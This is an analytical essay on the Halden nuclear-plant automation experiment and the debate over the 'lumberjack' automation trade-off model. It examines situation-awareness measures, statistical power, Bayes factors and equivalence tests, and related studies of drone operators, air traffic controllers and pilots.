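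Wickens and colleagues also argued that IPAQ partly measures general knowledge of the plant. For example, a licensed operator knows before the scenario starts that pressure matters when relief valves open. They are right about the score, but this does little to explain the result, because the same operators worked at all four degrees of automation with the same training. Their general knowledge should have raised all four scores about equally, which would tend to hide a difference between the conditions rather than create one.

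A better alternative explanation is that operators got hints from the software. If the more automated versions stopped at an unmet condition and showed which one it was, operators would have learned from this that the relief system was important. Their IPAQ scores would then rise even if they had not followed the plant any more closely before the software stopped.

### Asking after the event

Endsley's main objection is that operators filled in IPAQ at the end of the scenario, when they might already have worked out what had happened. One crew might notice the open valve during the periodic test, and another only after the reactor trip. Both could then give the same ratings, although the second crew had misunderstood the plant for most of the scenario. Endsley called this hindsight bias, the tendency to judge earlier events using what one learned later.

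Skraaning and Jamieson replied that the valve was a recurring problem throughout the scenario, so operators did not have to recall an isolated event. They also cited Endsley's own view that experts rely more on a running memory, which they update as they work, than on passively memorized facts. They asked why a retrospective test should be less suitable than other SA measures that depend on the same kind of memory.

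This addresses the concern that operators had forgotten what happened, but not the concern about hindsight. Operators who continually update their memory of events remember their latest understanding, and a recurring fault gives a crew more chances to correct an earlier mistake. The lumberjack model concerns what operators know when the automation fails, which a questionnaire at the end cannot measure.

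The Halden data would allow a partial check of whether IPAQ measures awareness that helps people respond. If it does, crews with higher scores should have closed the block valve sooner at any given degree of automation. A clear relationship would strengthen the case for IPAQ, although solving the problem quickly might itself have raised a crew's score.

### What counts as a validated measure

Endsley called IPAQ unvalidated and said its only cited sources were two unpublished internal documents. Jamieson and Skraaning posted a supplement with the study's scales and instruments in July 2019, but publishing a questionnaire does not show that it works. Skraaning and Jamieson replied more broadly that no measure of SA has been sufficiently validated for process control, so the criticism applies to any SA measure and is not very informative.

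Scores on freeze probes have correlated with task performance in some studies but not in others. de Winter, Eisma and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment*, reviewed studies that compared performance with scores on SAGAT, a freeze-probe measure. Among 190 people in a simple driving simulator, the scores correlated with avoiding crashes (r = 0.44). In a study of control-room operation with 36 participants, they did not correlate significantly with performance. Some of the positive results may reflect general ability, since people with good working memory are likely to do well on both the task and the test.

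Jamieson and Skraaning also accused Wickens and colleagues of a double standard, because the 2014 meta-analysis had accepted indirect measures of SA. The complaint is justified. If IPAQ is too indirect to count against the model, some of the studies that support the model's prediction about SA should count for less too. That would weaken the evidence for the prediction, but it would not make IPAQ a better test of it.

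### Why the researchers did not pause the simulator

Halden researchers designed IPAQ partly to avoid interrupting crews. When a simulation stops for questions, operators have to answer from memory and then pick up where they left off. de Winter and colleagues noted that the evidence on the harm this does is mixed. Endsley found only minor effects, while McGowan and Banbury found that interruptions worsened performance. de Winter and colleagues also argued that blanking the screens removes information that operators normally look up and don't need to memorize.

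In the Halden task, asking whether a relief valve is open could also prompt the crew to check it and so help them find the fault being studied. Asking about many other valves as well would partly disguise the purpose, but in a scenario this long, even a general reminder to check valve positions might help them.

Loft accepted that pausing a high-fidelity simulation is often difficult and unwelcome, and sympathized with the choice of IPAQ for that reason. Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), including Endsley, also noted in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* that the need for freezes limits the use of SAGAT in real-world settings.

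However, a simulator is easier to stop than a plant, and researchers have used freeze probes with licensed operators. *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (2026) describes an experiment that combined SAGAT questions with eye tracking. Its 41 participants, 33 of them licensed nuclear operators, worked in teams of two or three. Pausing may still change how operators work afterward.

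The choice of questions matters as much as the timing. *Evaluating situation awareness in the control room* presents another Halden measure, PASU, whose developers thought that existing freeze probes focused too much on trends in process parameters. After analyzing control-room work, they asked crews about the status of safety functions and main plant systems as well. A question about whether the pressure relief system is working properly would test awareness of the disputed valve much more directly than a rating of importance does.

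### The eye-tracking measure behind IPAQ

IPAQ was developed from an earlier Halden measure called VISA, the Visual Indicator of Situation Awareness. Experts chose the areas of the control-room displays that carried important information in a given scenario, and researchers used eye tracking to measure operators' attention to them. VISA did not interrupt the crew, but researchers had to score the eye movements by hand, which took too much work to be practical. For IPAQ, experts still chose parameters specific to each scenario, but a questionnaire replaced the eye tracking.

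To support this approach, Skraaning and Jamieson cited two studies from the 1990s in which VISA correlated with SACRI, a freeze-probe measure for control rooms. The correlations were −0.52 and −0.53, both statistically significant. These negative correlations support VISA only if lower scores meant better SA on just one of the two measures. If higher scores meant better SA on both, the correlations would imply that operators who looked more at the important displays tended to know less about the plant, which would count against VISA.

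Reversed scales are fairly common in this research. In *Developing Eye Movement-based Situation Awareness Measurement in Multi-Module Operation*, Kim and Kim (2026) asked participants with some nuclear background about past, present and future trends in nine plant parameters, and scored the answers so that a higher SACRI score meant better awareness. They also measured how disordered each person's eye movements were. More disorder went with lower SACRI scores (r = −0.40 for eye movements within one reactor's displays). The correlation is negative because higher SACRI scores are better, whereas more disorder is worse.

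If the VISA correlations do have this explanation, they are moderately encouraging for VISA. Squaring them shows that the two measures had about 27 or 28 percent of their variation in common. But they are correlations between VISA and SACRI, and IPAQ is a different test. Even a measure that correlates well with VISA need not correlate with SACRI. If r₁ is the correlation between IPAQ and VISA and r₂ the correlation between VISA and SACRI, the correlation between IPAQ and SACRI can lie anywhere in the range

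r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

If r₁ is 0.50 and r₂ is 0.52 after correcting the sign, the correlation between IPAQ and SACRI could be anything from −0.48 to almost 1. To guarantee a positive correlation, r₁ would have to be above about 0.85. The eye-tracking studies make the idea behind IPAQ more plausible, but only a study that gave people both IPAQ and a freeze probe could show whether the two agree.

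Some independent evidence suggests that eye movements can be informative. De Winter and colleagues had 86 participants watch six dials for about ten minutes and press a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. Every 90 seconds the screen went blank and participants reported the state of the dials. How often people looked at a dial during a crossing predicted how many crossings they detected (r = 0.78 across individuals), while scores on these freeze probes were only weakly related to performance. The task favors eye tracking, because people can hardly notice a pointer crossing a line without looking at it. In a control room, operators also have to understand what they see, such as a stuck valve, and Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, warn against relying on eye tracking alone to evaluate awareness. Unlike eye tracking,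 IPAQ doesn't record attention as it happens.

### Overlapping confidence intervals

Endsley also doubted the rise in IPAQ scores because the 95 percent confidence intervals, which give a range of plausible values for each average, overlapped a great deal across the four degrees of automation. Skraaning and Jamieson answered that interpreting overlap this way is a common mistake when the same people work in every condition. They are right, as a small invented dataset shows.

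Suppose five crews agree with the experts on the percentages of items shown below. The two high-automation columns contain the same five scores, but for different crews.

| Crew | Low automation | High automation, version 1 | High automation, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 44 | 66 |
| B | 50 | 55 | 44 |
| C | 60 | 66 | 87 |
| D | 70 | 73 | 55 |
| E | 80 | 87 | 73 |
| Average | 60 | 65 | 65 |

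In both versions the average rises from 60 to 65. The confidence intervals are about 40 to 80 for low automation and 45 to 85 for high automation, so they overlap almost completely. They are wide because some crews are much better than others at any degree of automation.

A within-crew test ignores those stable differences and looks at how much each crew changed. In version 1 the changes are 4, 5, 6, 3 and 7. Their average is 5 and their standard deviation is 1.58, which gives a confidence interval for the average change of

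5 ± 2.78 × 1.58 / √5

or about 3 to 7. Every crew improved by a similar amount, and p is about .002. In version 2 the changes are 26, −6, 27, −15 and −7. The average is still 5, but the interval for the change runs from about −20 to 30, and p is about .6.

The separate intervals for low and high automation are the same in both versions, so their overlap cannot show whether automation made a difference, and Endsley's objection fails. Better statistical reasons for caution about the IPAQ result are that the overall test just missed significance and that operators in the same crew did not give independent answers.

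### What the operators' complaints mean

The operators' own reports gave statistically much clearer results. As automation increased, operators rated their cooperation with the software as worse and reported more difficulty with being out of the loop. Wickens and colleagues count these ratings as support for the lumberjack model. They suspected Jamieson and Skraaning of discounting data that did not fit their argument, and asked why the researchers had collected the ratings if the ratings had so little to offer.

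Loft made the best case for taking the complaints seriously. Experts respond to a heavy workload by changing their methods, putting off less urgent tasks and accepting solutions that are good enough, so they can keep performance steady for some time while the work gets harder. On this reading, operators realized that a further problem might exceed their capacity, and their ratings were an early warning of strain that had not yet affected performance. For example, one crew member might spend the whole test keeping track of the software, and the crew would manage until a more serious disturbance required that person elsewhere.

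Skraaning and Jamieson agreed that operators' opinions matter, but said that if researchers trusted those opinions blindly, there would be no reason to run experiments. They suggested that unfamiliar software, a dislike of automation or the experimenters themselves might have influenced the ratings. They had also complained that the literature leaves unclear whether being out of the loop is a cause of lost SA, an effect of it or the same thing. If they are right, it is hard to say which prediction a rating of out-of-the-loop difficulty would confirm.

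Their caution about the ratings they discount also applies to the workload scores, which came from operators too. Jamieson and Skraaning count the absence of a fall in workload against the model, but if unfamiliar software made cooperation seem worse, it could also have made the work feel harder and hidden a real reduction in workload. The model makes a prediction about workload, which is a reason to include those ratings in the test, but unfamiliarity could still have affected them.

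The competing explanations lead to different expectations, which a new experiment could check.

| Explanation of the ratings | What it predicts | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning of a real cost | Difficulty persists after practice, and crews that report more of it cope worse when demands rise | Train crews fully, then add a harder fault and time how long they take to resume the procedure by hand |
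| Unfamiliar software | Difficulty shrinks with experience | Repeat the ratings over weeks of use |
| Dislike of automation | Operators with negative views report more difficulty however well they follow the software | Ask about attitudes before the first session, and test whether operators know which steps the software has completed |
| Influence of the experimenters | Ratings depend on what operators think the researchers expect | Use staff who do not know the predictions, and give every crew the same neutral instructions |

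More than one explanation could be true. Unfamiliar software can cause real difficulty, and crews will be new to it when a plant first installs it. The early ratings would then be a useful warning about introducing the system, even if the difficulty disappeared within a year.

Each crew used each version of the software in only one scenario, so the ratings cannot show whether a crew's opinion of a version changed with practice. Every scenario also included a stuck valve, so the ratings do not clearly show whether operators found the more automated versions hard to work with all along or only once the procedure stopped. Runs without a fault would be needed to tell which.

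## What non-significant results from eight crews can show

As the Halden software took over more of the procedure, operators' ratings changed significantly, but crews' response times and task-performance (OPAS) scores did not. Jamieson and Skraaning treat the performance results as evidence against the lumberjack model. Wickens and colleagues replied that eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference. They added that researchers who claim an effect is absent must ensure their experiment has enough statistical power to detect it, and must report that power.

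Results with a high p-value are compatible with no effect, but they may be equally compatible with a delay of 30 seconds. They count against such a delay only to the extent that the experiment was likely to detect one.

### The power of the original experiment

Calculating power requires assuming an effect size. A common measure for experiments with several conditions is Cohen's f, which is the standard deviation of the conditions' true averages divided by the standard deviation of scores within a condition. By convention, 0.25 is a medium effect and 0.40 is a large one.

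Suppose response times within a condition have a standard deviation of 60 seconds, and the average rises in equal steps from manual work to the highest degree of automation (DOA). A medium effect then means crews are about 40 seconds slower at the highest DOA than in manual work, and a large effect means they are about 64 seconds slower.

Power also depends on how consistent crews are from one condition to the next, because comparing each crew with itself removes only the stable differences between them. The correlation between a crew's scores in different conditions, ρ, measures this consistency. With n crews and k conditions, the strength of the signal is

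λ = n × k × f² / (1 − ρ)

For eight crews, four conditions, a medium effect and a correlation of 0.5, λ is 8 × 4 × 0.0625 / 0.5, or 4. The test has 3 and 21 degrees of freedom, so F must exceed about 3.07 to be significant at the 5 percent level, which happens in about 30 percent of experiments when λ is 4. The table repeats the calculation for other values, assuming normally distributed scores and the same correlation between every pair of conditions.

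| Correlation between a crew's scores | Power for a medium effect | Power for a large effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 68% |
| 0.8 | 67% | 98% |

Researchers usually aim for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. If a crew's scores in different conditions correlate at 0.5, the experiment would miss a medium effect more often than not and a large one about a third of the time. Reaching 80 percent for a medium effect would take about 24 crews. The correlation at Halden may well have been low, because each crew met a different disturbance in each condition.

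A test for a steady trend, like the one Jamieson and Skraaning applied to situation awareness, would have more power. Its power would be roughly 48 percent for a medium effect and 86 percent for a large one, assuming a correlation of 0.5 and equal steps between conditions.

About 22 operators answered the questionnaires, which gave more values to test than the performance measures did. If those operators had been independent, the overall test would have had more than a 75 percent chance of detecting a medium effect at the same correlation. Operators in the same crew were not independent, so the actual chance was lower, but the experiment was probably still better at detecting changes in ratings than in performance. The difference in the number of values may therefore partly explain why the ratings showed significant effects and performance did not.

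### The reanalysis with two more scenarios

Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledged that power may have been somewhat low for response time and task performance, so they added equivalent data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. They put the power of this larger analysis at 0.94, and DOA still had no significant effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). Endsley repeated the complaint about sample size in 2024 without mentioning the reanalysis, and Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out the omission in their reply.

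They also rejected her suggestion that they consider power unimportant. They support calculating it before an experiment, to decide how many measurements to collect, but think calculating it afterward from the observed effect is a questionable practice.

Many statisticians share that view. *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026), a post on the statistics blog Replication Index, notes that dozens of articles have warned against the practice, though often without explaining the reason well. Another post there explains that observed power is only the p-value in another form. A non-significant result always comes with low observed power, so the calculation cannot show whether the experiment was too small or the effect does not exist.

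The power of 0.94 must have been calculated for an effect size that Jamieson and Skraaning assumed, because observed power would be only a little above 0.1 with a p-value of .78. Their 2024 reply repeats the figure without giving that effect size.

An experiment can have 94 percent power to detect a very large effect but little power to detect a modest one, so the relevant question is the title of Giner-Sorolla, Montoya and colleagues' (2024) article on sample size, *Power to detect what*. If the reanalysis had 94 percent power to detect a delay of two minutes, it provides little evidence about a delay of 30 seconds, which might still matter in a plant.

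We can estimate a plausible effect size by assuming that the two added scenarios gave every crew two more results at each DOA, for 96 in all, and that automation affected every crew in the same way. A power of 0.94 would then correspond to an f of about 0.30 if the correlation is 0.5, or 0.42 if it is zero. In the example with a standard deviation of 60 seconds, those values are differences of about 48 and 68 seconds between manual work and the highest DOA.

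On these assumptions, the reanalysis was a much better test than the original, but it added scenarios without adding crews. If automation slows some crews and helps others, eight crews are still a small sample for estimating the average effect, however many scenarios each completes.

The lumberjack model predicts that performance when automation fails gets worse as DOA rises, but not by how much, so it does not help settle which effect size to use. The 2014 meta-analysis used only ranks, so it cannot supply a figure either. The model's supporters can fairly ask critics to report statistical power, but they also need to say how large a decline they expect.

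### What random ordering protects against

Each crew met a stuck valve four times, so practice could have affected the comparison between degrees of automation. Endsley objected that the researchers had not reported a test for order effects, and that with four conditions and eight crews they could only partly balance the order.

Skraaning and Jamieson answered that they had randomized the order of conditions separately for each crew, as this kind of design normally requires. This protects against systematic bias. If every crew had run the manual condition first, practice would have made the automated conditions look better than they were. Random ordering gives every condition the same chance of benefiting from practice, so it does not favor either side of the dispute.

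Random ordering can leave any one experiment unbalanced. With independent random orders for eight crews, a given DOA comes last for exactly two crews about 31 percent of the time. It comes last for four or more crews about 11 percent of the time.

If crews got 20 seconds faster with each run, one of two conditions would typically gain an advantage of about 13 seconds by chance, because its runs came later on average. The statistical test allows for this by treating it as random variation, but that makes a real effect harder to detect. The researchers could recover some of the lost statistical power by including run order in the analysis, if they recorded the order in which each crew met the conditions.

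Randomizing the order of runs also doesn't make later failures as surprising as the first, when the model's defenders expect automation to harm performance most. If automation delayed crews by 60 seconds on their first run and not at all afterward, the expected difference across all four runs would be only 15 seconds, which a study of eight crews would be very unlikely to detect.

Analyzing only each crew's first run would leave eight results divided among four conditions, with a 38 percent chance that at least one degree of automation never came first for any crew. It would also mean comparing different crews, which would lose the main advantage of testing every crew in every condition.

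### The missing side of the trade-off

Wickens and colleagues also objected that the experiment did not measure routine performance. The experiment can still test the predicted loss, and a convincing finding of no loss would contradict part of the model whatever happened in routine work. But it cannot show whether crews gained the predicted routine benefit without the loss or never gained the benefit at all.

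Without that measure, the experiment also lacks a check on its sensitivity. If the same eight crews had completed ordinary valve tests significantly faster with more automation, that result would show that the software changed their performance and that an experiment of this size could detect such a change. A null result for the fault would then be more informative, though the effect during the fault could still have been smaller or varied more between crews.

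A designer needs to know the size of the gain from automation as well as the size of the loss. If automation saves ten minutes on each routine test, a plant might accept a 20-second delay in handling a rare fault that develops slowly, but even that delay is hard to justify if automation saves no time. The comparison also depends on how dangerous the fault is, since a short delay during a dangerous fault can outweigh many hours saved.

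The simulator logs might partly substitute for a scenario without a fault. If they record when each step of the periodic test ended, researchers could compare how quickly crews worked before the stuck valve affected the procedure. But crews who had already encountered one stuck valve might have slowed down to look for another.

### Bayes factors and the choice of alternative

Loft thinks that how much a null result can show is partly a judgment call. Jamieson and Skraaning see no logical reason to dismiss null findings as uninformative, especially because they suspect that lumberjack effects outside the laboratory are trivially small. Loft proposed using Bayes factors in future research and to reanalyze the Halden experiment and earlier studies of experts.

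A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the same data. Unlike an ordinary significance test, it can support the hypothesis of no effect. On the scale Loft cites, a factor above 3 is weak evidence, above 5 moderate, above 10 strong and above 100 very strong.

Suppose researchers count how many of eight crews respond more slowly at the highest DOA than in manual work, and the answer is four. If automation makes no difference, each crew has a 50 percent chance of being slower, and the probability of getting exactly four is

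70 × 0.5⁴ × 0.5⁴ = 0.273

where 70 is the number of ways to choose four crews out of eight. Now suppose automation slows crews enough that each has an 80 percent chance of being slower. The probability of exactly four is then

70 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2⁴ = 0.046

Dividing the first probability by the second gives a Bayes factor of about 6 in favor of no effect, which is moderate evidence.

The result depends heavily on the alternative. The table uses the same four crews out of eight each time.

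| Alternative to "no effect" | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|
| Each crew has a 60% chance of being slower | 1.2 |
| The chance could be anything from 50% to 100%, all equally likely | 2.5 |
| Each crew has an 80% chance of being slower | 6.0 |

The data are evidence against a strong tendency but provide almost no evidence about a weak one. Power calculations have the same limitation, but researchers cannot compute a Bayes factor without specifying the alternative hypothesis.

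Skraaning and Jamieson called Bayesian methods a compelling option but worried about replacing one broken method with another, because initial beliefs about the hypotheses can be highly subjective and lead to ambiguous results. One such belief is about how large the effect would be if it existed, and the table shows that changing it can change the Bayes factor.

The other concerns how plausible each hypothesis was before the experiment. It affects what a reader concludes from the Bayes factor, but not the factor itself. With a factor of 6, a reader who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely would end up 86 percent confident that there is no effect. A reader who initially thought an effect nine times as likely as no effect would end up only 40 percent confident.

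The worry is justified, but it is not a good reason to avoid the method. The two sides could agree on a few plausible effect sizes before seeing new data and report a Bayes factor for each. If all the Bayes factors supported the same hypothesis, the disagreement about initial beliefs would matter less. Otherwise, readers could see which assumption changed the result.

### How large a cost the data can exclude

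Researchers can directly test a claim that the downside of more automation is negligible. PsyTeachR's *Equivalence Testing* explains that they cannot test whether an effect is exactly zero but can test whether it is too small to matter. They set a boundary in each direction at the smallest effect that would be of practical or theoretical interest, then run a one-sided test against each boundary. At the 5 percent level, they can conclude that the effect is negligible if the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies between the boundaries.

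Suppose eight crews are on average 5 seconds slower at the highest DOA than in manual work, and these differences have a standard deviation of 60 seconds. The 90 percent confidence interval is

5 ± 1.895 × 60 / √8

or about −35 to 45 seconds. If a delay of one minute is the smallest that matters for safety, the experiment has shown that any average difference is negligible. If 30 seconds matters, it has not, even though the difference is nowhere near significant. With the same average and spread, it would take 18 crews to bring the interval within 30 seconds of zero.

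Plant experts should choose the boundary before anyone looks at the results, based on how quickly the fault becomes dangerous. A safety question may need only the boundary on the harmful side, since faster fault handling would not be a reason to reject the software.

Applying this to Halden requires knowing the average difference between conditions and how much it varied from crew to crew. In their 2018 slides, Jamieson and Skraaning gave direction and effect size for the significant results but no statistics for response time or task performance. Endsley complained that they had not provided trend data, and they accused her of wanting speculative trends reported as systematic effects. Publishing the average difference with its confidence interval would let both sides see how large a performance loss remained possible, without requiring anyone to treat the difference as a real effect.

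The p-values from the larger reanalysis give a rough upper limit on the effect in standard deviations, but not in seconds or OPAS points. This limit is the largest true effect that would produce a p-value at least as high as the reported one in 5 percent of experiments. For the difference between manual work and the highest DOA, it is about 0.4 standard deviations for both measures if the correlation is 0.5, and between 0.5 and 0.6 if the correlation is zero. These figures again assume that there were 96 results, and also that automation affected all crews alike, with equal steps between conditions.

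If crews' response times had a standard deviation of 60 seconds, the data would exclude average delays longer than about 22 to 32 seconds. That would rule out a medium effect, which would be 40 seconds, but not a small one, which would be about 16 seconds by the usual convention.

These limits are probably too narrow, because automation is unlikely to affect every crew equally. If repeated scenarios from the same crews added no independent information, the limits at a correlation of 0.5 would rise to about 0.65 standard deviations for response time and slightly more than 0.7 for task performance. The reanalysis therefore provides evidence against a large average performance loss across repeated faults. It does not rule out a small or possibly medium loss, or a larger one confined to the first failure.

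## Other experiments with professionals or realistic simulators

Besides the valve experiment, Jamieson and Skraaning cite three more studies from the Halden programme and four from outside it to support their doubts. Endsley examined three of the four outside studies and saw trends favoring the lumberjack effect. Most of the seven studies did not compare degrees of automation during a failure. Of those that did, the most direct test with professionals was a 2001 experiment on airline pilots, which supports the model.

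### The other Halden-programme studies

Jamieson and Skraaning could not reproduce the experts' ranking of the 1998 study's six scenarios by level of automation. The study's design also makes its performance results hard to use. The original researchers sorted a pool of scenarios by level of automation and by complexity, then adjusted the ones they chose to fit the plan. Crews therefore faced different events at different levels of automation. If they did worse in a highly automated scenario, the cause might have been the automation or harder events. Jamieson and Skraaning call the results of their own reanalysis ambiguous, and the study's results on failure performance don't support either side.

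The 2002 French experiment comes closer to testing the trade-off, because it measured both routine and failure performance. Participants worked with three degrees of procedure automation on EDF's full-scope simulator, FITNESS. They carried out routine procedures more efficiently with more automation, F(2,10) = 6.80, p < .014. The degree of automation had no significant effect on failure performance, situation awareness or workload.

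Jamieson and Skraaning describe the participants in the French study as mostly engineers on one slide and as licensed operators in a summary table. The first description is more believable. They offer it as a possible reason for the missing effects, which they would be unlikely to do if it were wrong, and the table entry is word for word the same as the one for the later experiment with licensed crews. The French study therefore used a realistic simulator, but most of its participants were not professional operators.

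The experiment was also very small. If each participant worked in all three conditions, the 10 error degrees of freedom imply six participants, since 2 × (6 − 1) = 10. With six people and a correlation of 0.5 between a person's scores in different conditions, it had about a 20 percent chance of detecting a medium effect on failure performance and a 44 percent chance of detecting a large one.

The routine result makes the null result a little more informative. Its F value corresponds to a partial eta squared of 0.58, a very large effect. If failure performance had fallen by as much as routine efficiency rose, and people's scores were equally consistent on both measures, the experiment would probably have detected the loss. It could easily have missed a loss half that size. Since using the software was optional, some participants may also have done more by hand than their condition implied.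 The original Halden report concluded that assessing the effect of procedure automation would require more sensitive and valid measures.

In 2009 researchers at Halden used the HAMBO simulator to test automation that took the plant from a cold start to 50 percent reactor power and monitored for basic deviations. Operators supported it when something failed. None of them were used to automation that actively controlled a whole plant, which should have made it easier for them to lose track.

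The experiment was mainly about other questions, including how transparent the automation was and how many people should staff several reactors. Jamieson and Skraaning describe the search for out-of-the-loop episodes as exploratory. The researchers looked for unusually low situation awareness or task performance. A process expert watching the crew also pressed a button to mark when it fell out of the loop and when it came back. Experts then filtered the candidate episodes using video, simulator logs and interviews. They judged crews to have been in the loop in 127 cases and probably out of it in 17.

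Process experts analyzed the 17 probable events in a final round. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected performance problems under high automation were absent, which implies that the experts did not confirm the 17 events as cases of those problems.

This is useful evidence that professional operators do not routinely perform very badly when a machine runs the plant, but it is a weak test of the trade-off. The experiment did not vary the level of automation, so it does not show how the same crews would have performed with less of it. The search for outliers could also detect only crews that did much worse than the rest, so it would miss an effect shared by all of them, such as high automation slowing every crew by 30 seconds.

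Rare events are also hard to rule out. Even if the researchers had 144 independent cases and confirmed no out-of-the-loop events in any of them, the true rate could still be as high as about 2 percent, the upper limit of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval. A designer might worry about that rate if the consequences were severe.

### Scores for the outside studies

Calhoun, Draper and Ruff (2009) had people reroute drones at three levels of automation. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell had people supervise four armed drones at four levels of automation. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman gave air traffic controllers an aid for detecting conflicts between aircraft. In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001)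 gave airline pilots an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft.

Jamieson and Skraaning, who criticize the model, copied the scores in this argument from the 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, who defend it. The scores are often mistaken for Jamieson and Skraaning's own. Each score is a tau, the rank correlation between degree of automation and outcome.

| Study | Routine performance | Failure performance | Situation awareness | Endsley's reading |
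|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calhoun and colleagues | −0.816 | No score | 0 | Slower with more automation when it was unreliable (p = .16) |
| Cummings and Mitchell | 0 | No score | 0 | High automation worse (p = .07) |
| Metzger and Parasuraman | 0 | 0 | 0 | Better with the aid normally (p = .01), worse when it was unreliable (p = .14) |
| Sarter and Schroeder | 1 | No score | No score | Not discussed |

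Jamieson and Skraaning are right that these scores give little support to the model. They also suggested that removing the four studies would make the meta-analysis predict laboratory results better. The average tau for routine performance is 0.51 across all 16 studies and about 0.66 without these four, which average about 0.05 on their own. For situation awareness, removing them changes the average from −0.29 to about −0.40.

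Four of the 16 studies did not find better routine performance with more automation, and three of those four are in this group. If the type of participant made no difference, at least three of the four would fall in this group by chance about 3 percent of the time.

However, the pattern depends on a doubtful score. Endsley reports that the controllers in Metzger and Parasuraman's study did significantly better with the aid in normal conditions, which is hard to reconcile with a routine score of zero. Perhaps the article contains several measures and the aid improved only some of them. Counting the study as a benefit raises the chance figure from 3 to about 14 percent, and the contrast between professionals and students is then no longer impressive.

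Only one of the four studies has a score for failure performance, and that score is zero because a difference was not significant. The meta-analysis therefore has too little data on professionals to show that they avoid the predicted loss.

Jamieson and Skraaning also gave their own valve experiment a 1 for situation awareness. Under the meta-analysis's rules, an experiment with four conditions gets a 1 only if every pair of conditions differs significantly and in the same direction. They found a significant linear trend, which is a weaker result, so the score is almost certainly too high.

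### What happened in the drone experiments

The dispute about Calhoun and colleagues' experiment is over what to call an imperfect aid. Ruff and Calhoun (2013) appear to summarize the same experiment in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*. People supervised one drone or three and rerouted them at three levels of automation. They took longer at the high level because they spent time checking whether the aid was right.

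A tau of −0.816 fits that description, because with three conditions it can mean that people did significantly worse at the highest level than at the other two, where they did about equally well. The meta-analysis counts this result as routine performance, where it contradicts the model, and Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that the study conflicts with the lumberjack effect. Endsley treats slower work with an unreliable aid as a failure effect, where it would support the model. The two readings may also rest on different comparisons, since a difference with a p-value of .16 would have been scored as zero.

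The study offers little support for either reading. Its six participants were military personnel working outside their specialty, and Ruff and Calhoun say it served as a check that the simulation worked. The participants were also slow because they distrusted the machine, with reason, and checked its work, not because they lost track of a task the machine was doing, as the model proposes. The experiment supports the practical point that automation can slow people down if they have to verify its work and the display makes verification slow.

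Cummings and Mitchell's experiment is better documented, but both sides have described it inaccurately. The 12 participants were undergraduate and graduate students, reserve officer trainees and active-duty military personnel, recruited for experience with drones, the military or flying. Jamieson and Skraaning list them as active-duty military personnel. The participants trained for 90 to 120 minutes and then completed two 30-minute sessions, which ran about four times faster than real time.

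Each participant supervised four drones on a mission to destroy air defenses. The drones flew themselves, and the experimenters varied only the help with scheduling:

- **Manual:** a table of targets, deadlines and next expected actions.
- **Passive:** the same information as a color-coded timeline.
- **Active:** the timeline, with predicted periods of high workload highlighted and a recommendation for relieving them.
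- **Super-active:** the timeline, with software that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it.

Three people worked at each level of automation. One session contained seven unexpected events and the other 13. The number of events clearly affected performance (p = .001), but the level of automation had only a marginal effect, F(3,10.8) = 3.04, p = .076.

Endsley cites this marginal result as evidence that management by exception, in which the machine acts unless someone objects, made performance worse. That description fits the super-active level, but in the harder session the super-active group's scores did not differ significantly from those of the manual and passive groups. The active group, which had the second-highest level of automation, did significantly worse than all the others.

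Cummings and Mitchell traced the problem to how people used the recommendations. The display highlighted workload bottlenecks up to 15 minutes ahead, although predictions that far ahead were much less reliable than those for the next five minutes. Under pressure, operators treated all the predictions as equally likely. They kept asking to postpone future targets, which added to their work and distracted them from what the drones were doing at the time. The automation did not fail in either session, yet people with the aid did badly because it drew their attention to the wrong thing, while people with more automation did fine, and a steady trade-off would not predict either result.

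One part of the experiment does resemble an automation failure. Commanders sometimes sent a text message removing a target from the orders. The super-active software could still fire on it, so the operator had to remember the message and use the veto, which was available for up to 30 seconds before each action. This is close to what Skraaning and Jamieson call a systemic failure, since the software worked as designed but its instructions were out of date.

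Operators destroyed eight wrong targets, seven of them in the harder session. The super-active group made more of these mistakes than the passive and active groups, even though it scored best on questions asked during the mission about what was currently happening (p = .084). Cummings and Mitchell suspected that these operators had become content to let the computer fire without checking it against the latest orders. They may be right, but the manual group also made more mistakes than the two middle groups. The differences between levels were not significant, and eight mistakes among four groups of three people are too few to tell whether the explanation is correct.

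In both this experiment and the Halden one, people with more automation scored somewhat higher on a test of awareness but did not clearly perform better when something went wrong. Cummings and Mitchell attributed the higher scores to having fewer actions to perform and more time to watch the screens. But the super-active group did no better at predicting what would happen next, the part of situation awareness an operator needs to use a veto in time.

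### Controllers and pilots with unreliable aids

Metzger and Parasuraman ran their study because of proposals to let pilots choose their own heading, altitude and speed and take primary responsibility for keeping clear of other aircraft. Air traffic controllers would then need help monitoring traffic they no longer directed. They tested experienced, fully qualified controllers (20, according to Endsley) with and without an aid that detected conflicts.

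Endsley reports that controllers did better with a reliable aid than they did manually (p = .01). They tended to do worse with an unreliable aid than with none, but the difference was not significant (p = .14). Controllers always completed the unreliable condition last, so practice should have helped them in it. This is one reason Metzger and Parasuraman thought the decline could matter in safety-critical work.

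Of the three studies Endsley discusses, this one best supports her view, because its participants were experts and its results go in both predicted directions. It is still weak evidence of a loss. It also compares manual work with only one aid, so it cannot test the lumberjack model's further prediction that a highly automated aid will do more harm than a modest one.

Sarter and Schroeder assigned 27 pilots to three groups of nine, and each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice built up on the aircraft. One group had no aid. A second had a status display, which told them about the icing, and the third had a command display, which told them what to do about it. A command display has a higher degree of automation than a status display because it takes over a later stage of the task.

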